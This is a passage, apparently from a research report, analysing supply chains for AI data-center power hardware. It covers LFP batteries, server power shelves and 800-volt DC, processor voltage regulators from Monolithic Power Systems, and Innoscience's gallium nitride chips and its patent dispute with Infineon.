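| Inverters | About 40% of US volumes in 2025, by the maker's nationality, but not only for storage |
| Complete storage systems | Four of the five largest makers in the world |
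| Remote service | No market-wide figure; depends on the supplier and the contract |

The cathode is the cell's positive electrode and its most important ingredient. The 99% figure for cathode material is a Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimate that the Coalition cites. The figure for cells comes from the International Energy Agency, as Tabuchi, Plumer and Stevens report in the New York Times. They also report that China made more than 90% of the cells' main components. Processing of battery-grade graphite, which is used in the negative electrode, is nearly as concentrated, with about 90% in China according to the Coalition. Rack batteries that use nickel-based cells avoid the LFP cathode but still need graphite.

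Supply of the electronics is less concentrated. American and European companies such as Analog Devices, Texas Instruments, NXP and Infineon are major suppliers of the measuring chips, though Chinese chip designers now offer alternatives. Who wrote the firmware on the board often matters more than who designed the chip. A Chinese cell maker that delivers complete racks usually also supplies the battery management system (BMS) and its firmware, but a buyer who orders bare cells can use another supplier's BMS.

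Tesla (2025) says that all its storage products can receive firmware updates and that it has developed software to control and dispatch them remotely. Tesla therefore appears to control the software in the Megapacks at Colossus 2, even if Chinese companies made nearly all the cells. If so, the cells are mainly a supply risk. A complete system from a Chinese integrator could also carry a tampering risk if the seller kept remote access. This concern contributed to the removal of CATL batteries from a US military base.

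Korean makers are also trying to supply the electronics. LG's JF2 AC Link combines LFP batteries with power control and grid-forming ability, and it met Nvidia's requirements for AI data center equipment in September 2026, according to 황. Samsung SDI sells a similar package of batteries, power conversion and energy management.

### LFP production outside China

By early 2026, US factories could assemble about 70 GWh of complete storage systems a year and make about 20 GWh of cells, according to the Coalition. The country installed 57.6 GWh of storage in 2025, so at full output the factories could assemble more than that amount but make only about a third of the cells for it. US factories made no storage cells in 2024.

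Most of the new capacity belongs to Korean companies that had built plants for electric vehicles and then found too few buyers. LG converted a factory in Holland, Michigan. In July 2025 it planned more than 30 GWh of US storage-cell capacity by the end of 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla is making LFP cells for energy storage in the US*. At a trade fair in November 2026, it advertised more than 50 GWh in North America. That is nearly as much as the US installed in 2025, but a new battery line can take a year or more to reach its rated output. Samsung SDI recently started mass production of its SBB 2.0 LFP storage system at its US plant, The Korea Times reports.

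Tesla is also moving away from Chinese cells. It signed a $4.3 billion agreement with LG for LFP cells from Lansing, Michigan, where production is due to start in 2027, according to Energy-Storage.news' *LG Energy Solution’s US$4.3 billion agreement with Tesla*. Tesla says in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that it has begun to ramp up its own lithium, cathode and LFP production, but it gives no quantities. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a Kentucky plant to LFP with technology licensed from CATL, so its American-made cells will still depend on Chinese know-how.

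South Korea itself still makes little LFP. Its battery industry developed around nickel-based cells, and based on International Energy Agency figures, all countries other than China together produced about 1% of LFP cells in 2024. In late 2025, LG announced its first LFP storage line in Korea, which would start in 2027 and initially make only about 1 GWh a year. SK On, the third large Korean battery maker, plans to start mass production of its next storage system in the third quarter of 2027. For American data centers, the main alternative to Chinese LFP cells is therefore Korean companies' production in the United States.

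These factories still need Chinese materials. A kilowatt-hour of LFP cells contains about two kilograms of cathode powder, so making 20 GWh of cells a year requires about 40,000 tons. The Coalition found no large LFP cathode producer outside China. Tesla's cathode plant could become one, but Tesla's own cell lines would probably use most of the output. Since July 2025, China has restricted exports of the technology for making LFP cathodes, which makes it harder for newcomers to learn the process. In October 2025, it also threatened to limit exports of some battery materials.

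Cost is another obstacle. US-made LFP cells cost more than imports even after tariffs, unless the buyer receives a 30% tax credit, according to Borecraft, a blog that cites research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. AI developers could probably afford the difference, but utilities and solar developers have thinner margins, and a cell industry needs their orders too.

Other chemistries could reduce the need for LFP. LG is showing a design that pairs sodium-ion batteries with solid-state transformers. Google is working with the US company Form Energy on a 300 MW iron-air battery in Minnesota. Iron-air batteries use cheap, widely available materials, but they discharge slowly over several days, so they cannot smooth the second-by-second swings in power demand from AI training. Most large sites will keep buying LFP for the next few years. Analysts cited by Tabuchi and colleagues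 expect US manufacturers to need at least five years to make enough LFP cells for domestic demand, and much longer to build supply chains for the components.

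## Server power supplies

Megmeet, a power electronics company in Shenzhen, began bulk deliveries of power supplies for AI data centers to North American customers around the start of 2026. Taiwanese companies still lead this business. Much of the industry now assembles its units in Southeast Asia, though probably with many Chinese parts. Nvidia and its suppliers are preparing to replace 54-volt distribution in the rack with 800-volt DC, but by late 2026 they had shipped only small quantities of the new equipment.

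### Inside a power supply

A 33-kilowatt power shelf, a common size in current AI racks, holds six 5.5-kilowatt power supply units. Alternating current enters each unit through a fuse and an input filter. The filter's coils and capacitors stop the unit's fast switching from sending electrical noise back into the building's wiring.

The next stage is power-factor correction. A simple rectifier would draw current only in short bursts near the peak of each AC wave, which would heat the wiring more for the same power. The power drawn is P = V × I × PF, where the power factor, PF, is 1 when the current follows the voltage exactly. At 240 volts, a 5.5 kW unit draws about 23 amperes at a power factor of 1, but 33 amperes at 0.7. To bring the power factor close to 1, a microcontroller compares the current with the shape of the voltage wave tens of thousands of times a second and adjusts how long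 a power switch stays on. The switch and an inductor, as in the rectifier of a UPS, charge a bank of capacitors to about 400 volts.

These capacitors keep the unit running through a very short interruption. Supplying 5.5 kW for one AC cycle takes about 92 joules. If the next stage can work until the capacitors' voltage has fallen from 400 V to 320 V, their total capacitance must be about 3.2 millifarads, because ½ × C × (400² − 320²) = 92. That requires several large electrolytic capacitors, which age quickly when hot. Jared Huntington, a power engineer at Nvidia, says that every 10°C of cooling roughly doubles their life (Miller 2026, *Liquid Cooling is Coming to the Power Shelf*).

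An isolated converter then lowers the 400 volts to about 50. Transistors chop the DC into AC at 100,000 cycles per second or more, a transformer lowers the voltage, and more transistors turn it back into DC. A higher frequency allows a smaller transformer core, because the core's magnetism has less time to build up in each half cycle, so a transformer that handles several kilowatts fits in the palm of a hand. No wire connects the transformer's two coils, so a fault on the high-voltage side should not reach the servers or a technician.

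Many units have one microcontroller on each side of the transformer. The one on the output side measures the voltage and adjusts the switching when the servers' demand changes. It also sends temperatures, currents and fault codes to a controller for the whole shelf. The shelf controller passes them to the rack manager, a small computer that supervises the rack and can often switch units off or install new firmware.

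| Part | Chips that do the work |
|---|---|
| Input filter | None |
| Power-factor correction | High-voltage power switches, gate drivers, current and voltage sensors |
| Isolated converter | High-voltage switches on the input side, low-voltage switches on the output side, gate drivers, and isolators that pass signals between the two sides |
| Output | A transistor that disconnects a failed unit, with a small control chip |
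| Digital controller | One or two microcontrollers or signal processors, and a communication chip |

The chips in a power supply can come from a different country than the unit itself. The German chipmaker Infineon supplies silicon carbide switches for a Megmeet power shelf that takes in three-phase power directly, according to Voice&Data's *Infineon and Megmeet advance 800 VDC AI data centre power systems*. Megmeet's earlier single-phase units used Infineon's silicon switches. But Megmeet sells monitoring equipment for individual units, shelves and whole racks, so its hardware customers may also depend on its software.

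### How spare units cover a failure

All the units in a shelf feed the same copper busbar. Each one lowers its output voltage slightly as its current rises, so the load spreads evenly among them. If a unit fails, its output transistor disconnects it from the busbar, and capacitors on the output briefly supply current until the other units increase theirs. A technician can then replace the failed unit while the servers keep running.

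A new power rack from Vertiv holds 30 units of 30 kW and delivers up to 800 kW, according to Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands 800 VDC portfolio for high-density AI data centres*. Twenty-seven units could carry that load, so three can fail. At 800 kW, losing three units raises the output of each remaining unit from about 26.7 kW to 29.6 kW.

Spare power supplies do not help when the same fault affects every unit. If the AC feed fails, every unit on it stops, and the servers need a battery or a second feed. A faulty firmware update could also stop all the units if staff installed it on the whole shelf at once.

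### Why 800 volts

A rack that uses 1 megawatt (MW) draws about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts and 1,250 amperes at 800 volts, a reduction by a factor of 14.8. Heat loss grows with the square of the current, so the same conductor loses about 220 times less power at 800 volts. In a busbar with a resistance of 10 micro-ohms, the loss drops from about 3,400 watts to 16. Designers can use part of this gain to save copper, since an 800-volt busbar with a tenth of the copper would still lose about 22 times less power than the 54-volt one.

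According to Nvidia, a 1 MW rack running at 54 volts could need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and its power shelves could take up 64 rack units of height (one unit is about 4.4 centimeters), more than an ordinary rack has. Newer shelves need less space. Megmeet's liquid-cooled shelf fits 110 kW into two rack units, so ten of them could supply 1 MW from 20 units. They would still fill nearly half the rack, and they would not reduce the amount of copper needed.

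The 220-fold reduction applies only to wiring that now carries 54 volts, and the gain is much smaller in the rest of the building. A 1 MW load on a 480-volt three-phase supply draws about 1,200 amperes in each of three conductors. At 800 volts DC, the same load draws 1,250 amperes in each of two conductors. With conductors of the same size, DC uses a third less copper and loses about 28% less power.

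### Which conversion stages disappear

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are developing 800-volt DC power through the Open Compute Project. According to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, more than 80 companies are building products to the shared specification. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* describes three layouts and gives target dates for each.

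| Layout | Where AC becomes 800-volt DC | Target date | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | In a separate rack beside the computing racks | Third quarter of 2026 | AC power supplies inside the computing racks |
| Power center | In one unit for a whole row, up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 | The separate power racks |
| DC power block | In blocks of 4.8 MW for a data hall | 2029, with solid-state transformers | The 480-volt transformer, its switchgear and the AC distribution behind it |

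The power rack is the easiest to install because it plugs into the existing 415- or 480-volt supply, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of conversions. Vertiv's power rack converts AC to 800 volts DC. In the computing rack next to it, a shelf of DC-to-DC converters replaces the AC converters and lowers the 800 volts to 54, so the server trays work as before.

A conversion stage can be removed only if the server tray accepts 800 volts. In Nvidia's Kyber rack design, a 64-to-1 converter beside the processor lowers 800 volts to about 12. According to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, it takes up 26% less area than a design with several stages. ServerNews' *Navitas и NVIDIA создали плату питания мощностью 24 кВт для ИИ ЦОД* reports that Nvidia and the US chip company Navitas showed a 24 kW board in October 2026 that also converts 800 volts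 directly to 12, using gallium nitride switches. A 1 MW rack would need at least 42 such boards. TechInsights' *PCIM 2026 Confirms Datacenter Power as the Semiconductor Industry's Most Pressing Challenge* reports that some suppliers have shown converters from 800 volts to 6, though heat and very high currents make these hard to build.

The energy savings from removing the 54-volt stage appear modest. The Navitas board, which skips this stage, has a peak efficiency of 97%. Vertiv's 800-to-54-volt shelf reaches 98.5%. If the converter from 54 to 12 volts were 98% efficient, the two together would reach about 96.5%. Removing the stage would then save about 5 kW in a 1 MW rack. The larger benefit is the space it frees near the processors.

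Larger savings are possible upstream. Batteries can connect to the 800-volt line without an inverter because both use DC. Vertiv's power rack includes a battery that lasts at least 50 seconds, which should be long enough to replace a central UPS. Vertiv also offers a 5 MW solid-state transformer, which it says removes two or three conversion steps, according to DQ Channels' *Vertiv expands 800 VDC power architecture portfolio for high-density AI data centers*.

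The new layouts also need more protective electronics. A DC arc is harder to put out than an AC one because direct current never passes through zero. The shared specification therefore requires arc detectors, continuous insulation monitoring, and connectors that cannot be pulled apart under load. Some designs use +400 and −400 volts instead of a single 800-volt conductor and a return. The total voltage is the same, but each conductor is only 400 volts from ground, which puts less stress on the insulation.

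### Deployment by late 2026

Most new AI racks still use 54 volts. In June 2026, the market research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia's 800-volt power rack to be ready to ship in the third quarter, but only as an option for the Vera Rubin generation of processors. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) explains that a Vera Rubin rack draws about 225 kW, which conventional power supplies inside the rack can still deliver. A rack of the next generation, Rubin Ultra, will draw about 660 kW, which at 54 volts would raise the current from about 4,200 amperes to 12,200. TrendForce expects adoption to grow after Rubin Ultra launches in the second half of 2027 and to become widespread in 2028.

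The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast a longer wait, saying that large-scale use of racks built for 800 volts could slip beyond 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*. The forecasts may differ partly because they describe different equipment. A power rack can serve an existing building, while the full design requires new server trays.

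Suppliers' schedules suggest that volumes will be small until well into 2027. *Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power* (Tu, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Delta Electronics said in August that its high-voltage DC equipment had reached the shipment stage, with larger volumes to follow in 2027. In October, *AI吃電怪獸 800伏特電源革命開跑*, in the Taiwanese magazine 今周刊, reported that Delta still expected only small shipments by the end of the year, slightly more of them for ±400 volts than for 800. It also reported that Delta's Taiwanese rival Lite-On was validating its power rack and planned mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Vertiv describes its work as pilots and technical validation. None of these companies has named a large AI site that runs mainly on 800 volts.

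### Who makes the units, and where

Nvidia's list of 800-volt partners includes Delta, Lite-On, Megmeet and two US-based companies, Flex and Advanced Energy. How2Power (2025) reproduces a poster from Nvidia's exhibit that names most of them. Taiwanese makers long dominated the market for high-power server power supplies, according to Megmeet's annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), which presents Megmeet as one of the few mainland companies able to compete with them.

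| Company | Based in | Main locations of its electronics factories |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Taiwan | Mainland China, Taiwan, Thailand, India |
| Lite-On | Taiwan | Mainland China, Taiwan, Vietnam |
| Flex | United States | Mainland China, Mexico, United States, Europe |
| Advanced Energy | United States | Philippines, Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand |
| Megmeet | Mainland China | Mainland China, Thailand, India, United States |

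These factories make many products, and the companies rarely say which plant builds the shelves for a particular data center. The brand on a shelf, be it Taiwanese, American or Megmeet's, therefore doesn't show whether the shelf was assembled in China. Singapore Technology Week, a trade fair, lists Megmeet's manufacturing centers in all four countries but not what each one makes.

The industry has been moving production out of China. *Tariff Armageddon?* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, April 2025) found that the power, cooling and cable parts in Nvidia's GB200 racks came mainly from Southeast Asia and Taiwan, with some exposure to China. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) describes a continuing shift to Thailand and Vietnam to reduce political risk. Advanced Energy appears to have prepared for such a shift before it had the orders. In an earnings call published by AlphaStreet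 in late 2025, management said the company's new Thai factory could begin production within months of a decision and add more than $1 billion in yearly revenue.

Import figures do not show what share of server power supplies still comes from China, because importers can declare power supplies shipped separately as computer parts, in the same category as processor boards and memory. Patel and colleagues find that Taiwan dominates this category and that China is also a significant source.

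### What Megmeet has shipped

Megmeet's annual report describes a product range that runs from the grid connection to the processor, including solid-state transformers, an 800-volt power rack, battery shelves and 110 kW power shelves. Many of these products were not yet on sale in quantity. For most of 2025, the company sent customers samples and small trial orders. Bulk deliveries began at the end of the year, too late to have a material effect on its 2025 results.

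In August 2026, Megmeet told investors that it had been delivering in bulk to some large North American customers since the first quarter. It did not name the customers or give the number of units. Ordinary power shelves were the furthest along, followed by supercapacitor shelves, which smooth rapid changes in load. Megmeet expected shipments for Vera Rubin racks to grow in the second half of 2026 and in 2027.

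The 800-volt products were still in development and sample testing. Megmeet's managers expected large-scale demand for them to come later than demand for power shelves, and did not expect rapid growth in solid-state transformers for another one or two years. In October 2026, Megmeet and Nvidia showed a sealed, liquid-cooled power shelf with no fans, but Megmeet has not reported deliveries. Miller notes that Delta and Flex displayed competing designs at the same event.

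Megmeet's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its sales of power supplies for AI racks. Sales of its power supply division rose by about 61% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. If half of the division's 2025 revenue of 2.68 billion yuan came in the first half of that year, the increase was about 800 million yuan, or just over $110 million. Growth came mostly from power supplies for data centers and network equipment, so AI racks account for only part of it. By comparison, worldwide sales of AI server power supplies were $2.8 billion in 2024, according to a market estimate in Megmeet's annual report, and the market has grown quickly since. Megmeet's North American business is therefore real but probably still a small part of the worldwide market.

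The company's managers also told investors that almost no US company develops and makes comparable products, and that most capacity is in mainland China and Taiwan. The first claim is overstated, since Flex and Advanced Energy are American, but both rely heavily on factories abroad.

### Why the parts can stay in China

Final assembly of a power supply, like that of a UPS, is relatively easy to move. A new plant needs machines that place and solder parts on circuit boards, workers who fit the larger parts, and equipment to test the finished units, but it can keep buying parts from the same suppliers.

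Magnetics, the transformers and inductors in the supply, are often custom parts. Their makers press magnetic powder into cores, fire the cores in kilns and wind them with special wire. China has a large cluster of these companies. Sunlord, a Shenzhen producer of inductors and other electronic parts, reports rapid growth in its data center business in *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). Megmeet makes some of the wire for its own magnetics. A Megmeet plant in Thailand could import wire or finished coils from the parent company and still label the power supply as Thai.

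Japanese companies make high-quality electrolytic capacitors, but Chinese producers have a large share of world output. China also makes about half of the world's circuit boards. Making capacitors and circuit boards requires chemical processes and specialized suppliers that a new assembly plant does not provide.

The control chips also stay the same when the assembly line moves. Replacing a microcontroller fabricated in China would require new firmware and tests of how the power supply responds to sudden changes in load.

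Customer testing also slows changes to parts. An AI server company approves a power supply after long tests of heat, electrical noise, safety and reliability. A different transformer or capacitor can change the results, so a manufacturer that moves production has good reason to copy the approved parts list exactly. It can look for suppliers outside China later, one part at a time.

Megmeet's inventory suggests that parts are a constraint. It grew somewhat faster than sales in the first half of 2026. Managers explained that supply was tight and that some components have long delivery times, so the company had to order them well in advance. They did not say which components or where they came from.

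The Chinese share of these parts is unknown because makers of AI power shelves don't generally publish their parts lists, and some have probably replaced Chinese components where customers demanded it. Cost should not prevent more replacements. Patel and colleagues estimate that power, cooling and cables together made up less than 8% of the cost of parts in a GB200 rack, so buyers could afford to pay much more for a power supply without Chinese components. But they would have to find suppliers with enough capacity and then wait for the new design to pass its tests.

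## Power chips: voltage regulators and gallium nitride switches

The voltage regulator beside an AI processor delivers more than a thousand amperes through a few dozen small power chips. Monolithic Power Systems, a US company that designs such chips, has part of its production in China but does not disclose whether its AI products come from there. Innoscience, a Chinese company, leads the world market for gallium nitride power switches and is on Nvidia's list of suppliers for 800-volt equipment, but there is little public evidence that AI data centers use its chips in large numbers. The German chipmaker Infineon won a US import ban on some of Innoscience's products in a patent case, but the ban has probably had little practical effect.

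### How 25 stages supply one processor

A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. A single switch and coil for that current would be far too large to fit beside the processor and far too slow, so designers split the current among parallel stages. The processor needs 25 stages if each supplies 50 amperes.

Each stage has two transistors and an inductor, and all the stages feed the same output capacitors. When the upper transistor connects the inductor to the 12-volt supply, the current in the inductor rises. When the upper transistor turns off and the lower one turns on, the current keeps flowing but slowly falls. Manufacturers usually put both transistors, their gate drivers and a current sensor into one package a few millimeters across, called a power stage. A separate controller chip measures the voltage at the processor and sends each power stage the pulses that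 turn its transistors on and off.

If the stages switch 600,000 times a second, each cycle lasts 1,667 nanoseconds. To turn 12 volts into 0.8, the upper transistor has to be on for about 111 nanoseconds of each cycle, ignoring losses. With a 100-nanohenry inductor, the current rises by about 12 amperes in that time, so the current in a 50-ampere stage swings between about 44 and 56 amperes. If all 25 stages did this together, the total would swing by about 300 amperes. The controller therefore starts them one after another, 67 nanoseconds apart, so that the swings nearly cancel and only one or two stages draw current from the 12-volt supply at any moment.

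The capacitors handle changes in demand that are too fast for the stages. If the processor suddenly needs 400 amperes more and the stages take one microsecond to respond, a 10-millifarad bank of capacitors loses 400 A × 1 µs ÷ 10 mF = 0.04 volts, or 5% of the supply voltage. A slower response or fewer capacitors would deepen the drop.

These chips are numerous and hard to replace. A site that delivered 60 MW to processors like this one would have 60,000 processors and 1.5 million power stages. A technician can pull a failed power supply out of a running rack, but the power stages are soldered to the processor's board or to a module attached to it.

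### Why the stages must share the current

Left alone, the stages would not carry equal currents. The average current in one stage is

I = (D × Vin − Vout) / R

D is the fraction of each cycle in which the upper transistor is on, Vin is the 12-volt input, Vout is the output voltage, and R is the small resistance of the stage's transistors, inductor and wiring. If R is half a milliohm, leaving the upper transistor on for one nanosecond too long each cycle raises D × Vin by 0.0072 volts and the stage's current by about 14 amperes. The controller prevents this by comparing the current readings from all the stages and adjusting each stage's pulses by fractions of a nanosecond until the readings match.

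Balancing the current depends on accurate sensors. If one stage's sensor reads 20% too low, the controller raises that stage's current to about 62 amperes to make the readings agree. The stage's resistance then produces about 50% more heat than it should, and the stage ages faster. At a high enough current, the inductor's core cannot magnetize any further and the current rises sharply.

When a stage fails and stays off, the other 24 have to carry about 52 amperes each. A design with some margin can tolerate that, but many controllers shut down the whole regulator when they detect a faulty stage, in case the fault gets worse. The processor then stops, and a training run that depends on it may have to restart from its last saved state.

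An upper transistor that fails as a short circuit is more dangerous, because it connects the 12-volt supply to the processor through only the inductor. The current in that stage rises by more than 100 amperes every microsecond. The controller turns on the lower transistors to pull the output voltage down, and a fuse or protection chip disconnects the 12-volt supply. If these protections act too late, the excess voltage can destroy a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars.

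The controller's settings determine how strongly it reacts when the voltage moves away from its target, and bad settings can cause faults even when every part works. If the reaction is too weak, the voltage sags whenever demand jumps, and the processor may crash or make calculation errors. If it is too strong, the voltage overshoots and can oscillate. Engineers tune these settings for each board and store them in the controller, often in rewritable memory, so the controller is a more likely target for tampering than the power stages. The controller is also harder to replace with a different model, because that requires new settings and a new round of tests, while some makers sell power stages that fit the same spot on the board.

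### What Monolithic Power Systems makes in China

Monolithic Power Systems (MPS) designs both controllers and power stages but does not own wafer factories. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2024, the company's annual report to US regulators, sales to one customer through distributors or other intermediaries made up 17% of that year's revenue and were mainly of power products for AI. The same customer accounted for less than 10% of revenue in each of the previous two years, 2022 and 2023.

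The customer that accounted for 17% of MPS's 2024 revenue of about $2.2 billion bought roughly $375 million of chips. The report does not name the customer, but it is most likely Nvidia, because few other companies were buying AI hardware on that scale. The customer's share may have changed since then. The customer section of the 2025 report gives no such figure, and the share of MPS's revenue from servers and AI systems fell from 32.5% in 2024 to 25.2% in 2025.

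Monolithic Power Systems' *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists the countries where each step of production takes place. It adds countries to the previous year's list for every step except fabrication.

| Step | Countries in the 2024 report | Added in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating the wafers | China, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore | None |
| Testing the chips on the wafer | China, Taiwan, Singapore | Malaysia, South Korea |
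| Packaging | China, Taiwan, Malaysia | South Korea |
| Final testing | China, Taiwan, Malaysia | Singapore, South Korea |

MPS says suppliers in China still provide a "significant portion" of its manufacturing, packaging and testing capacity, and its largest testing sites are in Chengdu. It does not give a percentage or break down production by product, so Chinese foundries could make most of its chips for AI data centers or almost none.

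MPS may well make many of them elsewhere, because large AI customers can insist on a supply chain outside China and MPS can use its Chinese capacity for other products, such as chips for cars, notebooks and home appliances. But a chip that starts in a South Korean foundry can still go to China for packaging or testing. That would expose it to an export ban, as happened in 2025 with chips that Nexperia fabricated in Europe and packaged in China. A customer would have to ask MPS for the full route of each part.

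The company has been spreading its production more evenly across countries. It reports significant progress in adding capacity outside China, but warns that this may not be enough and that new partners could cost more. The longer list of countries in the 2025 report supports the claim but doesn't give production volumes, so a country could be listed for a single small production line.

How quickly MPS could replace its Chinese suppliers depends partly on its manufacturing process, which it developed itself and installs on its foundries' equipment. Most chip companies without factories design around a foundry's standard process. Because MPS uses its own, it can produce similar chips in several countries without redesigning them for each foundry. However, a foundry that has never run the process would need time to install it, and customers would have to approve the chips made there.

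Orders normally take 16 to 26 weeks to fill. MPS often builds stock ahead of demand, and its distributors hold some too, so an interruption of a few weeks might not affect server makers. A long one would force MPS to move work to its other suppliers, which may not have the capacity. MPS says a shortage of suitable foundry capacity has limited its sales before.

MPS names ten competitors in its report, including Infineon, Renesas, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, and several of the ten also sell regulators for processors. A server maker that has already tested boards with two suppliers' chips could switch between them fairly quickly, but one that has approved only MPS parts would first have to redesign and retest the regulator.

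Customers in Asia accounted for 92% of MPS's revenue in 2025, because manufacturers there assemble most of the world's circuit boards and servers. The chips usually reach the United States inside finished boards or racks, so import figures don't show them.

### What gallium nitride adds

Nearly all voltage regulators beside processors still use silicon transistors. Gallium nitride (GaN) is more useful in the earlier conversions, where voltages are higher. A transistor wastes energy each time it switches, because for a few nanoseconds it carries current while there is still a voltage across it. The average loss is roughly

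P = ½ × V × I × t × f

where t is the total time the transistor spends turning on and off in each cycle and f is the number of cycles per second. Take a transistor that switches 15 amperes at 400 volts and needs 40 nanoseconds per cycle. It loses 12 watts at 100,000 cycles per second but 120 watts at a million. A GaN transistor that needs only 10 nanoseconds loses 30 watts at a million cycles. Designers can therefore raise the frequency and use smaller transformers and inductors.

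GaN switches faster than silicon because it can withstand an electric field about ten times as strong. A GaN transistor can therefore be much smaller than a silicon one rated for the same voltage, with less resistance and less charge to move each time it switches. Manufacturers grow a layer of GaN a few thousandths of a millimeter thick on an ordinary silicon wafer, and the current flows sideways through the GaN layer.

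Silicon carbide (SiC) also withstands strong electric fields. Most SiC transistors carry current vertically through a chip cut from a solid SiC wafer, a design that suits 1,200 volts and above. SiC competes with GaN in server power supplies and has the advantage in solid-state transformers and large uninterruptible power supplies.

Innoscience wants to use GaN at every step from 800 volts down to the processor. *From 800 VDC to GPU Core* (Chou, 2026) describes a 12-kilowatt demonstration board that converts 800 volts to 48 volts, switching at 1 MHz. Its efficiency peaks at about 99% and is 98.2% at full load. A 1 MW rack would need at least 84 such boards. The figures come from Innoscience, and the article reads like company material, but the efficiencies are close to the 98.5% that Vertiv gives for its 800-to-54-volt shelf.

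Innoscience is less advanced in the final conversion. Chou reports tests of 15-volt GaN transistors at three to five million cycles per second, at least five times as fast as in the silicon example above. At that speed, a regulator could be small enough to fit under the processor, so the current would travel a few millimeters through the board instead of several centimeters across it. The power stage for this purpose was still in development in May 2026. An operator worried about Innoscience chips in today's equipment should therefore look first at power supplies and 48-volt converters.

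### Innoscience: a listing and a few agreements

Nvidia published its list of 800-volt suppliers in the summer of 2025. Innoscience was the only Chinese power chip maker on it, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Picks Innoscience as Sole Chinese Supplier for 800 VDC Power* (2025). (Megmeet, also Chinese, makes power supplies.) The other chip suppliers include Infineon, Texas Instruments, Navitas and onsemi, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's supreme court bans Infineon from selling GaN power chips in China*.

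Companies on the list are developing parts for Nvidia's design, but the listing does not commit Nvidia to buy any. In August 2025, TrendForce cited a Bloomberg report that Innoscience's chips were still in testing, with no formal orders. No public evidence of Nvidia orders has appeared since. Such orders might never become public, because makers of power supplies and converters, such as Delta or Megmeet, can buy the chips instead of Nvidia and deliver them inside their own products. In any case, 800-volt equipment was shipping only in small quantities in late 2026.

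Innoscience reports more progress with Google than with Nvidia. In February 2026, it announced that Google had designed Innoscience's GaN chips into AI hardware and that the two companies had signed a supply agreement, according to TrendForce's *Innoscience GaN Products Break Into Google’s Supply Chain* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the Nvidia listing because it concerns particular products. But the announcement doesn't include quantities, and a design can include a second supplier's chip as an alternative.

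Innoscience's size makes large deliveries plausible. According to TrendForce, it had 29.9% of the world market for GaN power devices in 2024, ahead of Navitas with 16.5%, EPC with 12.4% and Infineon with 10.3%. These shares cover every use of GaN, including phone chargers, so they don't show who leads in data centers. Innoscience was making 12,500 wafers a month in 2024 and plans to reach 70,000 by 2029. It was the first company to mass-produce GaN on eight-inch wafers, which have 78% more area than the usual six-inch ones. TrendForce cites a Chinese media estimate that the larger wafers cut the cost per chip by 30%.

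Price pressure from Chinese makers has also reduced the alternatives. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC plans to stop making GaN chips for other companies by 2027, and TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, attributes the decision to this pressure. Companies that design GaN chips but relied on TSMC to make them have to find another foundry. Navitas, an American rival on Nvidia's list, was one of TSMC's customers.

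Some Western chipmakers have agreed to work with Innoscience. Under an agreement from April 2025, the European company STMicroelectronics can use Innoscience's factories in China, and Innoscience can use STMicroelectronics' factories in Europe. In November 2025, Innoscience said that STMicroelectronics had launched a series of power chips based on Innoscience's GaN wafers. Onsemi, an American company, signed a memorandum with Innoscience in December 2025 to combine Innoscience's wafers with its own packaging for uses including AI data centers. The two companies planned to have samples in the first half of 2026.

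These details all come from Innoscience, as relayed by TrendForce, and signing a memorandum does not mean a purchase has been made. Still, the name on a GaN chip is a poor guide to its origin, because a chip from STMicroelectronics or onsemi could contain GaN from Suzhou, and a future Innoscience chip could come from a European factory.

Infineon is preparing large-scale GaN production outside China. It is investing about €1.1 billion through 2034 at Villach, Austria, with €319 million in public support, according to *Infineon steckt 1,1 Mrd Euro in Massenfertigung von GaN-Leistungshalbleitern in Villach* (Ridder, 2026). The plant will use 300-millimeter wafers, which have more than twice the area of Innoscience's, and is due to start at the end of 2027, about when TrendForce expects demand for 800-volt racks to begin growing quickly. The plant will still need gallium, which comes mostly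 from China.

### The patent dispute with Infineon

Infineon filed a patent complaint against Innoscience in 2024 with the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that can block imports that infringe US patents. Infineon cited four patents and later dropped two. In December 2025, an ITC judge found that Innoscience had infringed one of the remaining two.

The final decision, on May 7, 2026, was narrower than the judge's. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of the Commission’s Final Determination Finding a Violation of Section 337* (2026) finds a violation of two claims of that patent (numbered statements of what it protects) and declares four others invalid because the ideas were obvious. The agency banned imports of infringing products and ordered Innoscience to stop selling them in the United States. The president did not overturn the decision within the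 60 days allowed, as Semiconductor Today's *US ITC’s final determination on Infineon vs Innoscience upheld after review* reported in July. The patent expires in January 2036, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Semiconductor Devices and Products Containing the Same*.

Both companies claimed victory. Infineon (2026) announced that the agency had ordered import and sales bans on Innoscience's GaN products. Innoscience's law firm, Finnegan (2026), replied that the company had already redesigned its chips, that the agency had cleared the new ones, and that the bans affected only discontinued products.

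Innoscience is probably right that the ban does not keep its redesigned chips out of the American market. The agency's notice does not mention those chips, but it bans only products that infringe, and Infineon did not claim in its announcement that the current chips do. The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen also concludes that the ban has no practical effect, although it adds that the redesign was a significant expense for Innoscience.

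The order covers only chips, and products containing them, that Innoscience or its affiliates made or imported. It probably wouldn't cover a data center power supply that an unrelated company built abroad with one of the old chips.

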